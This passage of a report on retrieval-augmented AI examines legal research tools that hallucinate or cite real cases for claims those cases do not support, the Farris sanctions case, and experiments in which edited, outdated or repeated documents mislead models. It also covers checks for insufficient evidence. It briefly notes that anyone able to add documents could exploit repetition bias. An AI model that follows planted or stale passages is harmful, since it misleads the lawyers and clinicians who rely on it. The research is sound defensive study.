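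Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving any citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product added citations after writing the text and suppressed cases that its citation checker, KeyCite, had flagged as bad law. If so, readers saw the incorrect rule without the flag that could have warned them. A developer who filters the sources field should therefore also delete or redo any statement that depended on a removed source.

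Questions with false premises caused fewer problems than the researchers had feared. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the premise, and GPT-4 hallucinated on only two of the 22 questions.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the audit, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested only one of its tools, Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports Thomson Reuters' objection that Practical Law was not intended for research on cases and statutes. It also reports that Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, gave Westlaw's tool a question from one of the published failures. The question asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, though she had joined the majority.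 According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, Ask Practical Law AI had answered that she dissented because of her views on international copyright. Westlaw's tool correctly answered that she did not dissent.

Critics had said the audit tested the wrong product. Thomson Reuters then granted access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the product tested first.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the audit included types of question the company rarely or never saw. This is a fair objection to some of the questions, but it doesn't explain the nine hallucinations on 20 questions about well-established rules, which are ordinary research. Only the vendors know what customers ask, and Magesh and colleagues accept that their rate is not an estimate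 for everyday use. They chose hard questions to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the advertising implied.

Dahn was also quoted as claiming that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawSites gives the full passage, in which he goes on to talk about made-up case names and statutes. He may have been close to right about those, because most of the failures the audit describes involve real cases.

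LexisNexis's product chief, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate, and that a new version released in late April 2024 fixed many of the problems. He defended the advertised promise by saying it meant that users can click a link through to a real document. LexisNexis also used the results to promote Lexis+ AI, claiming in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

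### Later measurements

The rates in the audit are now out of date. Thomson Reuters has since released a newer assistant, CoCounsel Legal, and LexisNexis has released Protégé. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the audit covers neither.

The largest later comparison is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions of types common in private practice. Lawyers answered the same questions without AI. An answer counted as accurate if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements. In the tests, held in July 2025, the specialist products were accurate on 78% to 81% of questions, ChatGPT on 80% and the lawyers on about 70%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*.

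That is well above Lexis+ AI's 65% in 2024, but the questions, products and grading all differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress. The result is more useful as a reply to Dahn's objection, because about one in five answers to questions chosen to resemble ordinary practice still contained an error.

ChatGPT had web search switched on, so it also used retrieval, but without a vetted collection. It did as well as the products built on legal databases, whereas in the neurology test, restricting models to approved sites had raised every model's score. According to LLRX, the specialist products' advantage is in citations, because their databases record which cases later courts have overruled. Accuracy fell by 14 points on surveys of the law in all 50 states. Vendors promote these surveys, and according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), LexisNexis advertises that they take minutes instead of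 weeks.

The two market leaders are missing from the Vals results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its scores published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results may be better than those of the market as a whole.

In a randomized trial of how AI tools affect people's legal work, Schwarcz and colleagues assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with Vincent AI, which uses retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval, or with no AI. Both tools made the students much more productive. Students using o1-preview wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI had about as many as students without AI. This is the best evidence that retrieval over legal sources can save time without adding errors, at least for users doing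 supervised exercises in a study.

Newer general models have not reliably fixed the problem on their own. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, since superseded, produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, warns that evaluations are few and slow to appear, and that each tests particular tools on a particular task. Their results therefore can't be combined to show a trend.

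Invented cases seem to have become rare in products that search a legal database, and a careful user can work faster with one. There is much weaker evidence that these products have stopped citing real cases for claims those cases don't support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes this problem with the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. Asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, a tool might reply that the courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support the answer.

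### *United States v. Farris*

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with the same kind of error in a criminal case, *United States v. Farris*. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, represented a client who was appealing a longer sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of the brief, then worked on it for six hours. He did the same for the reply brief. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

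The authorities that the judges questioned were all real, but three quotations attributed to them were not. The brief also said that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. The brief cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case where nobody had shown that the defendant directed others, but that defendant had conceded doing so and won on an unrelated question of how to count participants. Howe admitted that AI had generated the quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft.

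By searching the cited documents for the exact words, a program could have caught the quotations but not the reversed outcome of *Washington*.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It held that the fact that his citations were real did not excuse him. It also cited the Stanford audit to warn lawyers that AI can introduce inaccuracies even when the tool comes from a trusted legal provider. Howe's client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

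*Farris* is one case, and the opinion doesn't indicate how often CoCounsel makes such errors. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions another, in which a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most of these probably involve consumer chatbots, as *Benchmarking Legal RAG* found for the incidents reported by early 2026. The count also reflects growing use of AI and closer attention from judges, so it is a poor measure of error rates.

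### The cost of checking

According to Magesh and colleagues, lawyers can either verify every statement and citation by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, or rely on answers of unknown quality and neglect their professional duties. The law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half. Stanford HAI reports that the firm developed no hard metrics because checking the output was so involved that it made efficiency gains "difficult to measure".

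Better accuracy does little to reduce the work of checking a legal memo. If a memo depends on ten answers and each is independently wrong with probability *p*, the chance that all ten are right is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. With *p* at 17%, the rate for Lexis+ AI in the audit, that chance is about 16%. With *p* at 1%, it is about 90%, so about one memo in ten would still contain at least one error. The lawyer would not know which memos those were, and would still have to check every statement.

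Dahn (2024), writing for Thomson Reuters in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, agrees that even at an error rate of 1%, "100% of answers need to be checked". He still considers the tools useful, because lawyers have always had to read the cases they cite, and an answer that leads them to the right cases sooner saves time even if part of it is wrong. Magesh and colleagues similarly recommend using these products as the first step of research rather than the last word.

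Dahn rates the risk of a wrong citation as low when the answer is correct, because anyone who reads the cited case will notice the error. Magesh and colleagues, however, consider a real case that doesn't support the answer potentially worse than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. Dahn's argument depends on the lawyer reading the case, but marketing a tool's citations as hallucination-free gives a busy lawyer a reason not to read it.

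The work needed to check an answer also depends on the answer's form. The pharmacist in the orlavin example had only two short passages to read. A lawyer checking the answer about abortion law would have had to open *Reynolds*, find the sentence, notice that the rule came from *Casey*, and discover that *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*. A system can reduce this work by giving fewer statements, each with the exact passage it relies on, but the lawyer still has to check whether that passage is good law.

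## When a retrieved document is wrong: the edited-evidence experiments

Most of the errors in the Stanford audit came from a poor search or a misread source. A false passage, like the misprint in the orlavin guide, can mislead a system that searches and reads correctly, and can pass the check for sufficient evidence.

The only safeguard left inside the system is what the model learned in training, and its effect depends partly on the prompt. A strict source rule tells the model to follow the documents even when they seem mistaken, while a soft one lets the model's prior knowledge override them. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often a false passage makes a model give up a correct answer under each rule.

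### One edited statement

The experiment used questions with known answers, each paired with a passage that supported the answer. For each question, the researchers chose a false answer of the same type, such as a different city, and changed only the one statement in the passage that gave the answer, so that it supported the false one. In their invented example, an institute was founded in Northbridge according to the original passage and in Southbridge according to the edited one.

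Each model first answered every question without documents. It then answered separately with the original passage and the edited one, under both a strict and a soft prompt, with the key statement near the beginning, middle or end of the text. The strict prompt called the documents "the primary source of truth" and asked for an answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft prompt told the model to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

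The main measure is the misleading rate. If *K* is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without documents, then

misleading rate = (questions in *K* where the model gives the chosen false answer after reading the edited passage) ÷ (all questions in *K*)

Using only *K* leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The measure also excludes other wrong answers and replies that contain both the right answer and the false one.

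In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, a question whose answer is *Tomb Raider*. The model gave that answer without documents, and again with the original passage under both rules. The researchers then edited the passage to support *Uncharted*, another adventure game. The model still answered *Tomb Raider* under the soft rule but answered *Uncharted* under the strict rule, so the question counts toward the strict misleading rate and not the soft one. The researchers picked this case afterward as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such switches happen.

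### Results for fifteen systems

Zhou and colleagues tested seven commercial models, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents, which are models trained with reinforcement learning to search for information. They switched off live search so that every system read the same passages. Averaged over all fifteen systems, the strict rule raised the misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three question sets. The table gives averages for one of them, TriviaQA.

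| Systems | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft | Accuracy with original passages, strict | Accuracy with original passages, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

For the commercial models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 20% to 25% under the strict rule and 8% to 13% under the soft one, depending on where the false statement appeared. Accuracy with the original passages was almost the same under both rules. A developer who tested only with correct documents would therefore see almost no difference between the two prompts.

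Even under the soft rule, which allowed them to reject the false answer, the search agents adopted it more than a third of the time. They may have learned in training to rely on whatever a search returns, but comparing them with the other models can't establish this, because the two groups differ in more than their training.

Medical exam questions gave similar results. Without documents, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 912 of 1,000 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. With edited passages, it switched to the false option on 21.4% of those 912 questions (about 195) under the strict rule and 9.8% (about 89) under the soft rule.

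False statements misled the models most often when they came at the end of a passage. On TriviaQA, the average strict rate was 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. In a separate check on two models, the end was again worst under the strict rule, but the order of the other two positions remained unclear.

The gap between the rules remained when the researchers reworded both prompts. Human reviewers also checked 1,000 edited passages and found that 88.1% were fluent, supported the false answer, kept the original relation and did not give away the right answer. Excluding the passages that failed this check widened the gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

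These rates apply only when the passage is false, which should be rare in a vetted collection. If one retrieved passage in 200 contains such an error and the strict rule raises the misleading rate by 12 points, the rule adds about six wrong answers per 10,000 questions that the model could have answered from memory (0.005 × 0.12 = 0.0006). This number grows in proportion to the share of false passages, so it depends mainly on how well the collection is maintained.

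### Overrides and corrections

A strict rule could still be worthwhile if it also made models accept more corrections from accurate documents. Zhou and colleagues examined this in a separate audit of 500 TriviaQA questions with two small open models. They counted harmful overrides, where a model was right from memory but adopted the false answer from the edited passage, and helpful corrections, where a model was wrong from memory but gave the right answer after reading the original passage.

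| Model | Harmful overrides, soft | Harmful overrides, strict | Helpful corrections, soft | Helpful corrections, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.5% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

Harmful overrides rose by 14.0 and 9.7 points, far more than chance would explain. The share of corrections accepted hardly changed, with 95% confidence intervals for the change of −5.1 to +1.0 points for Llama and −1.5 to +1.8 for Qwen, so the strict rule may have brought a very small gain or none. Both models accepted most corrections under either rule, probably because a model without a firm answer of its own is unlikely to reject the passage.

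The audit covers two compressed models with 8 billion parameters and one kind of trivia question. Larger models might respond differently.

### The case for the strict rule

RAG-Stress tests cases where the model knows the answer and the document is wrong, which is where a soft rule helps most. But many systems are built to answer from documents that are usually absent from the model's training data, such as a hospital's own dosing protocol, a company's contracts or last month's court rulings. The model can't check these documents against its memory. No model could recognize the misprint in the orlavin guide from memory, because orlavin doesn't exist outside the example.

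Models' memory can mislead them about recent changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals, cases in medicine, law, software or online platform policy where official sources replaced an earlier answer with a new one. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies' readings of the law. Without documents, twelve models scored 88% to 100% on medical reversals that were years old, but only 61% to 90% on recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

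Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models one up-to-date statement for each medical question and told them to follow it over their prior knowledge. The models corrected 97% to 100% of their errors and lost no correct answers. The researchers report this result only for that instruction, so a soft rule might have worked as well. But the soft prompt in RAG-Stress told models to prefer well-known facts, and an old recommendation can look like one to a model trained before the recommendation was reversed.

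A soft rule also weakens the link between an answer and its sources. If the model uses its memory to override a retrieved passage, the reader has no document to check the answer against, and the developer can't tell a justified correction from an invented one.

The strict prompt in RAG-Stress also goes further than the usual instruction to answer only from the sources. Under the usual instruction, a model can still refuse or report that a figure looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues told models to give a single short answer anyway, with no reasoning. Their soft prompt invited models to override the documents. The gap of 10.9 to 13.5 points is the difference between results under these two prompts, so it doesn't measure how much worse a model does when it is restricted to its sources but allowed to refuse.

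### Outdated documents

False passages in an approved collection were often true when someone approved them. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that clinical guidelines can go out of date between revisions that are years apart. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for example, that the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A hospital that still had the previous edition in its collection would get a well-sourced recommendation for a treatment that the association no longer recommends.

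Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly from memory and added one genuine but outdated recommendation, labeled with its year. With no instruction about conflicts, Qwen2.5-7B then got 37% of the medical questions wrong and Llama-3.1-8B got 30% wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. This comparison has the neutral baseline that RAG-Stress lacks, and it suggests that explicitly telling small models to defer to documents roughly doubles these error rates.

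Stronger models also abandoned correct answers. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers and 12 of 46 correct legal ones after seeing a single outdated document. The evidence in these tests was one line with a year and a recommendation. A real guideline contains more context, which might help the model recognize that the advice is outdated or might make the advice more convincing.

Putting dates on documents did little on its own. For 50 reversals, the researchers showed models the same old document twice, once with a current date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. Qwen2.5-72B correctly switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved much less. A publication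 date alone doesn't show whether a guideline still applies, because one from 2015 may still be in force while one from 2023 has been replaced.

If a collection's maintainers know when a document expired, they can also have software exclude it before it reaches the model. This is safer for most medical questions. In law, the old document often has to stay because a dispute about events in 2019 may depend on the rules of 2019, so stating its period of validity is more useful than removing it.

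Ranking newer documents higher gave a smaller benefit. Ahmed and colleagues built a search that weighted similarity and recency equally and added a small bonus for wording that indicates a document replaces an earlier one. The test collection held one current and two outdated documents per question. With correct dates, the share of correct answers that retrieval overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o in medicine, it fell from 62.1% to 52.9%. With incorrect dates, the search never chose the current document.

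All of these remedies need accurate records. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* shows how detailed they can be. Its team grades answers against about 40,000 vetted documents, ranked in three tiers: current guidelines and regulatory safety documents, then professional consensus statements, then textbooks and standard procedures. For each medical claim, the team records the issuing organization, year, version, region and target population where they apply. Another option is to replace guidelines that have long revision cycles with a continuously updated reference, such as *BMJ Best Practice* or UpToDate.

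### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when its findings are no longer reliable, but copies can remain in a collection without the retraction notice. Models rarely recognize these papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 prominent retracted articles. Without internet access, the models wrongly answered in 82% to 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted. A soft source rule would therefore offer little protection against retracted papers.

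Specialized research tools did no better in mid-2025. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, gave nine free tools five tasks on each of 15 retracted papers, including two questions about the retraction itself. ChatGPT 5 completed all five tasks correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for scientific literature, did so for none. Each also included six to eight of the papers in topic overviews without a warning, compared with three for ChatGPT 5. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of these tools draw on databases that are not regularly updated with retraction notices, though their test could not establish the cause.

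Better retraction data made a large difference for one of these tools, Consensus. In a test that MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without noting the retraction. The company then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators and the Retraction Watch database, and the tool cited five in a repeat test. Checking one famous case is not enough to evaluate a tool. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged a well-publicized retraction in Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, but in the magazine's test it cited 17 of the 21 papers without a warning.

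Removing a retracted study leaves in place any guideline that relied on it. The same thing happened in law when *Reynolds* preserved the overruled standard from *Casey*.

### Documents that contradict each other

Adding a current document doesn't reliably prevent errors if the outdated one remains. *HoH* (2025) found that outdated passages lowered accuracy and misled models even when current information was also available.

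Models favor some sources over others, but repetition can reverse the preference. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. Most models preferred information from a government body or newspaper to information from a private person or social media user. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's. Telling models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it. In a hospital's collection, an old dose might appear in a previous guideline, a ward handout and a set of training slides, while the new dose appears once. Software can delete exact duplicates but may miss the same claim in different words. Anyone who can add documents to a collection can exploit these weaknesses, so developers should control who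 can change the collection.

When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and gave no information about the sources, eight of the 13 models assigned it a probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. A developer who wants the model to refuse in such cases can't count on it to do so.

Labeling the better source may not be enough either. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports that three Qwen models almost always identified the source with the better track record, but swapping the two sources' records changed their final choices by at most 4 points. Other models responded much more strongly to the swap. When one document clearly outranks another, having software drop the lower-ranked passage is safer than putting both in the prompt with labels.

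Evidence from real medical literature supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models about medicines and gave them research abstracts from 1975 to 2025. They told the models to use only these abstracts or reply "Insufficient evidence", a rule close to the one a vetted system would use. When the abstracts contradicted one another, the answers shared 4% to 20% fewer words with the official Australian patient information than when the models received the top-ranked abstracts. Contradiction explains only part of this, because Mixtral, the model with the largest drop, had most of the same drop with the least contradictory abstracts, probably because they were also less relevant. Shared wording is a crude measure of accuracy.

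Some conflicts have no single right answer. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes conflicts caused by outdated information, where a model should prefer recent sources, from differences of opinion, where it should present each view neutrally. Two current guidelines from different countries can disagree for good reasons, and ranking by date would hide one of them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) proposes software that detects and classifies conflicts before the model writes an answer.

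A developer can also have the model report the conflict. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked models to state the documents' answer and their own answer separately, identify where the two conflict, and then decide. On questions where the researchers had swapped one name for another, accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 79.3% when the prompt only warned of possible conflicts. An output schema could have a separate field for each answer, so that a pharmacist would see that the approved guide and the model disagree about a dose. For a drug like orlavin, the field for the model's own answer would need an escape value, because the model could only guess.

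## Judging whether the retrieved evidence is enough

Even an accurate, up-to-date collection lacks the answers to some questions, and a search sometimes misses an answer that the collection contains. Either way, the model receives passages on the right subject without the fact it needs. The check for sufficient evidence has to detect this before the system returns an answer.

### Relevant and sufficient passages

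*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context, the passages that accompany it, as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in them. A plausible answer must be of the right type, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a program can apply it to a live question when nobody yet knows the right answer.

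Relevance is a much weaker property than sufficiency. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on the usual causes of the error, such as a mistyped address or a deleted page, is highly relevant but names no laboratory. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the Web at CERN, says the story is a myth, but the definition of sufficiency does not require a passage to be true. The misprinted dose in the orlavin guide would count as sufficient for the same reason.

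Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which means that the passages support one particular answer. Passages that entail an answer are always sufficient, but sufficient passages may not entail the reference answer. This happens when two people share a name and the reference answer is about one of them while the passages describe the other. Entailment works for checking a finished answer against its citations. A check that runs before the model writes an answer must judge sufficiency, because there is no answer to test yet.

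If a question takes several steps to answer, the passages are sufficient only if they state every link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't show where Bob was born, but the passages would be sufficient if they added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Passages can also be insufficient because they are ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't show which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a mention of his weekend train from Paris to Marseille would show that he lives in France. If the question itself is ambiguous, the passages have to distinguish its meanings and answer it. For "What sport does Mia play?", passages about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball are sufficient, because they answer the question for whichever Mia the user means.

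Under this definition, evidence can count as sufficient even when it omits an exception that changes the answer. Suppose the pharmacist asks about orlavin without mentioning the patient's kidneys, and the search returns only ORL-12, which gives the general adult dose. That dose is a plausible answer given the passage, so the evidence counts as sufficient, although the dose is four times too much for her. A check can detect a missing fact if the question or the passages point to it, but not an exception that neither mentions.

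### An automatic rater

Joren and colleagues automated the judgment with a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from May 2024. The model first lists the smaller questions it needs to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the original question and any arithmetic. It then answers them from the passages and labels the passages 1 (sufficient) or 0 (insufficient).

The researchers tested the prompt on 115 human-labeled cases, which they made harder by adding closely related text, so that a name from the question often appeared in passages that didn't answer the question. The model matched the human label in 87.0% of cases without a worked example in the prompt and in 93.0% with one. With the example, its precision and recall were both 93.5%, which works out to the model passing four insufficient cases and rejecting four sufficient ones. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy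 with the example could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

A crude alternative is to search the passages for the correct answer's exact words. This agreed with the human labels in 80.9% of cases, but it needs the answer key, so it is useful only for evaluation.

### Correct answers without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to sort questions from three public test sets. When the passages were insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and test set.

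They attribute most of this to knowledge from training. Some questions allowed a lucky guess, because the answer was yes or no, or one of two named bands. In others, the passages supplied some of the steps needed to reach the answer and the model filled in the rest. One question asked which role an actress had played in *Married... with Children*, and the passages listed actresses without their roles. Some cases were mistakes by the rater or by the model that graded the answers.

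A rule that refuses every insufficient case loses these correct answers. MuSiQue, one of the three sets, has questions that chain two to four facts, and the rater found the passages insufficient for 55.4% of them. GPT-4o was right on 83.4% of the sufficient cases and 61.4% of the insufficient ones, or about 71% overall. With strict refusal, it would have answered only 37% of all questions correctly. Joren and colleagues call such a rule "heavy-handed" and prefer to combine the label with the model's confidence.

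In a system restricted to vetted documents, however, much of this loss is intended, because an answer from memory has no source to check. The 35% to 62% range also depends on the questions. On the 115 cases with human labels, when the evidence was insufficient, five models answered correctly only 7.7% to 23.1% of the time, answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time, and refused the rest, so strict refusal would have lost few correct answers.

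The losses that matter more for such a system come from the check's own errors, when it rejects passages that do contain the answer.

### Models rarely notice the gap themselves

A developer could skip the separate check and tell the model to refuse when its passages are insufficient, but retrieval seems to make refusal harder. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient passages, which may be harder, so the comparison may overstate the effect. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused less often with retrieval, declining 52% of questions compared with 84.1% without it.

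In a larger test from September 2026, the RINSE developers, whose program scores whether evidence is sufficient, gave questions and passages to twelve models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages did not contain the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases. They also refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones, so a firmer instruction to refuse might have reduced unsupported answers only by increasing unnecessary refusals.

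### How RINSE scores evidence

RINSE runs before any model writes an answer. For the question "In what year was the director of *Parasite* born?", the evidence is sufficient if one passage says that Bong Joon-ho directed the film and another says that he was born in 1969. If a passage about the film's success at the 2020 Academy Awards replaces the one about his birth, the evidence is still relevant and contains a year, but it no longer answers the question.

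RINSE combines scores from three components, which its developers call readers:

- The coverage reader cuts the question into overlapping pieces of four tokens and finds the passage that best matches each piece. It measures the match by shared words, with rare words counting more, and by a small model that rates relevance. Without the birth passage, the pieces that include "born" should match poorly.
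- The span reader is a model trained either to mark an answer in a text or to choose "no answer". Its score is the margin by which the best candidate in any passage beats "no answer". The year 2020 could mislead it here.
- The cross-passage reader feeds the question and the five most relevant passages to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It ignores what the model would write and uses its internal state, a vector, instead. The score is how far this vector lies along the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in training. Because the model reads the passages together, the state can reflect that the birth year in one passage belongs to the director named in the other.

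For a question *q* and a set *E* of |*E*| passages, the total score is

*s*(*q*, *E*) = Σ [*h*ᵣ(*q*, *E*) − *c*ᵣ(|*E*|) − *μ*ᵣ] ÷ *σ*ᵣ

where the sum runs over the three readers. *h*ᵣ is a reader's raw score and *c*ᵣ is a correction for the number of passages. *μ*ᵣ and *σ*ᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in training, and they put all three readers on the same scale.

The correction is necessary because raw scores rise with the number of passages. If a reader keeps its best match from any passage, a hundred irrelevant passages give it more chances of a good match than five do. For up to 22 passages, the most used in training, the correction grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. For larger sets, the developers fitted a curve to training examples padded with passages from other questions. On a test set with up to 120 passages, this curve and a change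 to the cross-passage reader's training together raised accuracy from 0.673 to 0.773.

### What 0.837 means

The accuracy figures for RINSE come from pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without. RINSE scores both cases and is right if the sufficient one gets the higher score. A tie counts as half right, and guessing gives 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets. The best earlier method, the relevance-rating part of a 2023 system called Self-RAG, reached 0.746. GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 0.784 with Joren and colleagues' instructions. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, but the slowest 5% of cases took more than 600 milliseconds.

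The comparison with GPT-6 Luna is less favorable to RINSE than it appears. Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, so between 26% and 57% of its pairs were ties, depending on the dataset. For such a judge, pairwise accuracy equals the average of its accuracy on sufficient and insufficient cases, so Luna's labels were right about 78% of the time. RINSE produces a graded score, so a developer who wants a yes or no must choose a cutoff. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, RINSE's pairwise accuracy of 0.837 corresponds to correct labels in about 76% of cases. On that assumption, the two are about equally accurate, and RINSE's advantage is that it is fast and runs locally.

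Luna is two years newer than the model that scored 93% with the same prompt, so its lower result is probably due to harder cases. Its lowest result was 0.676 on NeoQA, a set of invented news events. NeoQA's insufficient versions leave out an article with a necessary fact but keep other articles about the same events.

RINSE was weakest on the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote to look answerable, scoring 0.684 to Luna's 0.799. These questions most resemble the case where a dosing guide covers the right drug but the wrong patient, so a hospital would have reason to prefer Luna, even though it is slower.

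The developers also tested RINSE on pairs of five-passage sets that two ordinary search programs had returned for the same question. Only one set in each pair held all the necessary passages. RINSE chose correctly in 81.3% of these pairs and Luna in 80.0%, so RINSE can also rank evidence that hasn't been artificially edited. But it became less accurate when the developers added 20 irrelevant passages, taken from other questions, to both sets in each pair. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.4%, and on one dataset from 92.5% to 79.0%.

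### Tests that give the label away

To test whether a program can recognize insufficient evidence, researchers need passages that don't answer the questions they are paired with. One easy way to make these pairs is to use questions about something else, but a program can then spot them by the lack of shared words. In the RINSE experiments, a simple count of shared words had a pairwise accuracy of 0.993 on a test of this kind, but only 0.573, barely better than guessing, on questions written about the passage itself. A vendor could therefore advertise 99% accuracy on the easier test for a program that can barely detect missing evidence when the passage is on topic.

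Replacing a necessary passage with an unrelated one has a similar flaw. In nearly 8,000 such substitutions, the removed passage typically contained 44.8% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, while the replacement contained 4.6%. The replacement was the worst match for the question in its set 94.0% of the time. A program could therefore identify the edited set by looking for a passage that doesn't belong, without judging whether the remaining passages answered the question.

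In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) found the same problem when they adapted SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with supporting evidence. Programs that used only text length or only word overlap did better than their semantic models. They kept SciFact as a cautionary example and built another test from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require two Wikipedia articles. Word overlap alone still scored 0.61 on that test, compared with 0.90 for their own system.

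Even a careful test may not predict how well a check works on other data. On the HotpotQA material, SURE-RAG scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.73. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers with and without hallucinations, GPT-4o scored 0.74 and SURE-RAG scored 0.33. A developer should therefore test a check on questions and passages from the collection it will be used on.

The opposite error is to label a case insufficient when the answer is still available elsewhere. To guard against this, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, deleted the decisive passage from the whole collection, then searched for other passages that stated the same fact and deleted those too. They also excluded questions that either of two models could answer from memory. The collection still contained the missing fact for an estimated 2.6% to 4.6% of the supposedly unanswerable questions.

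### Checking each required fact

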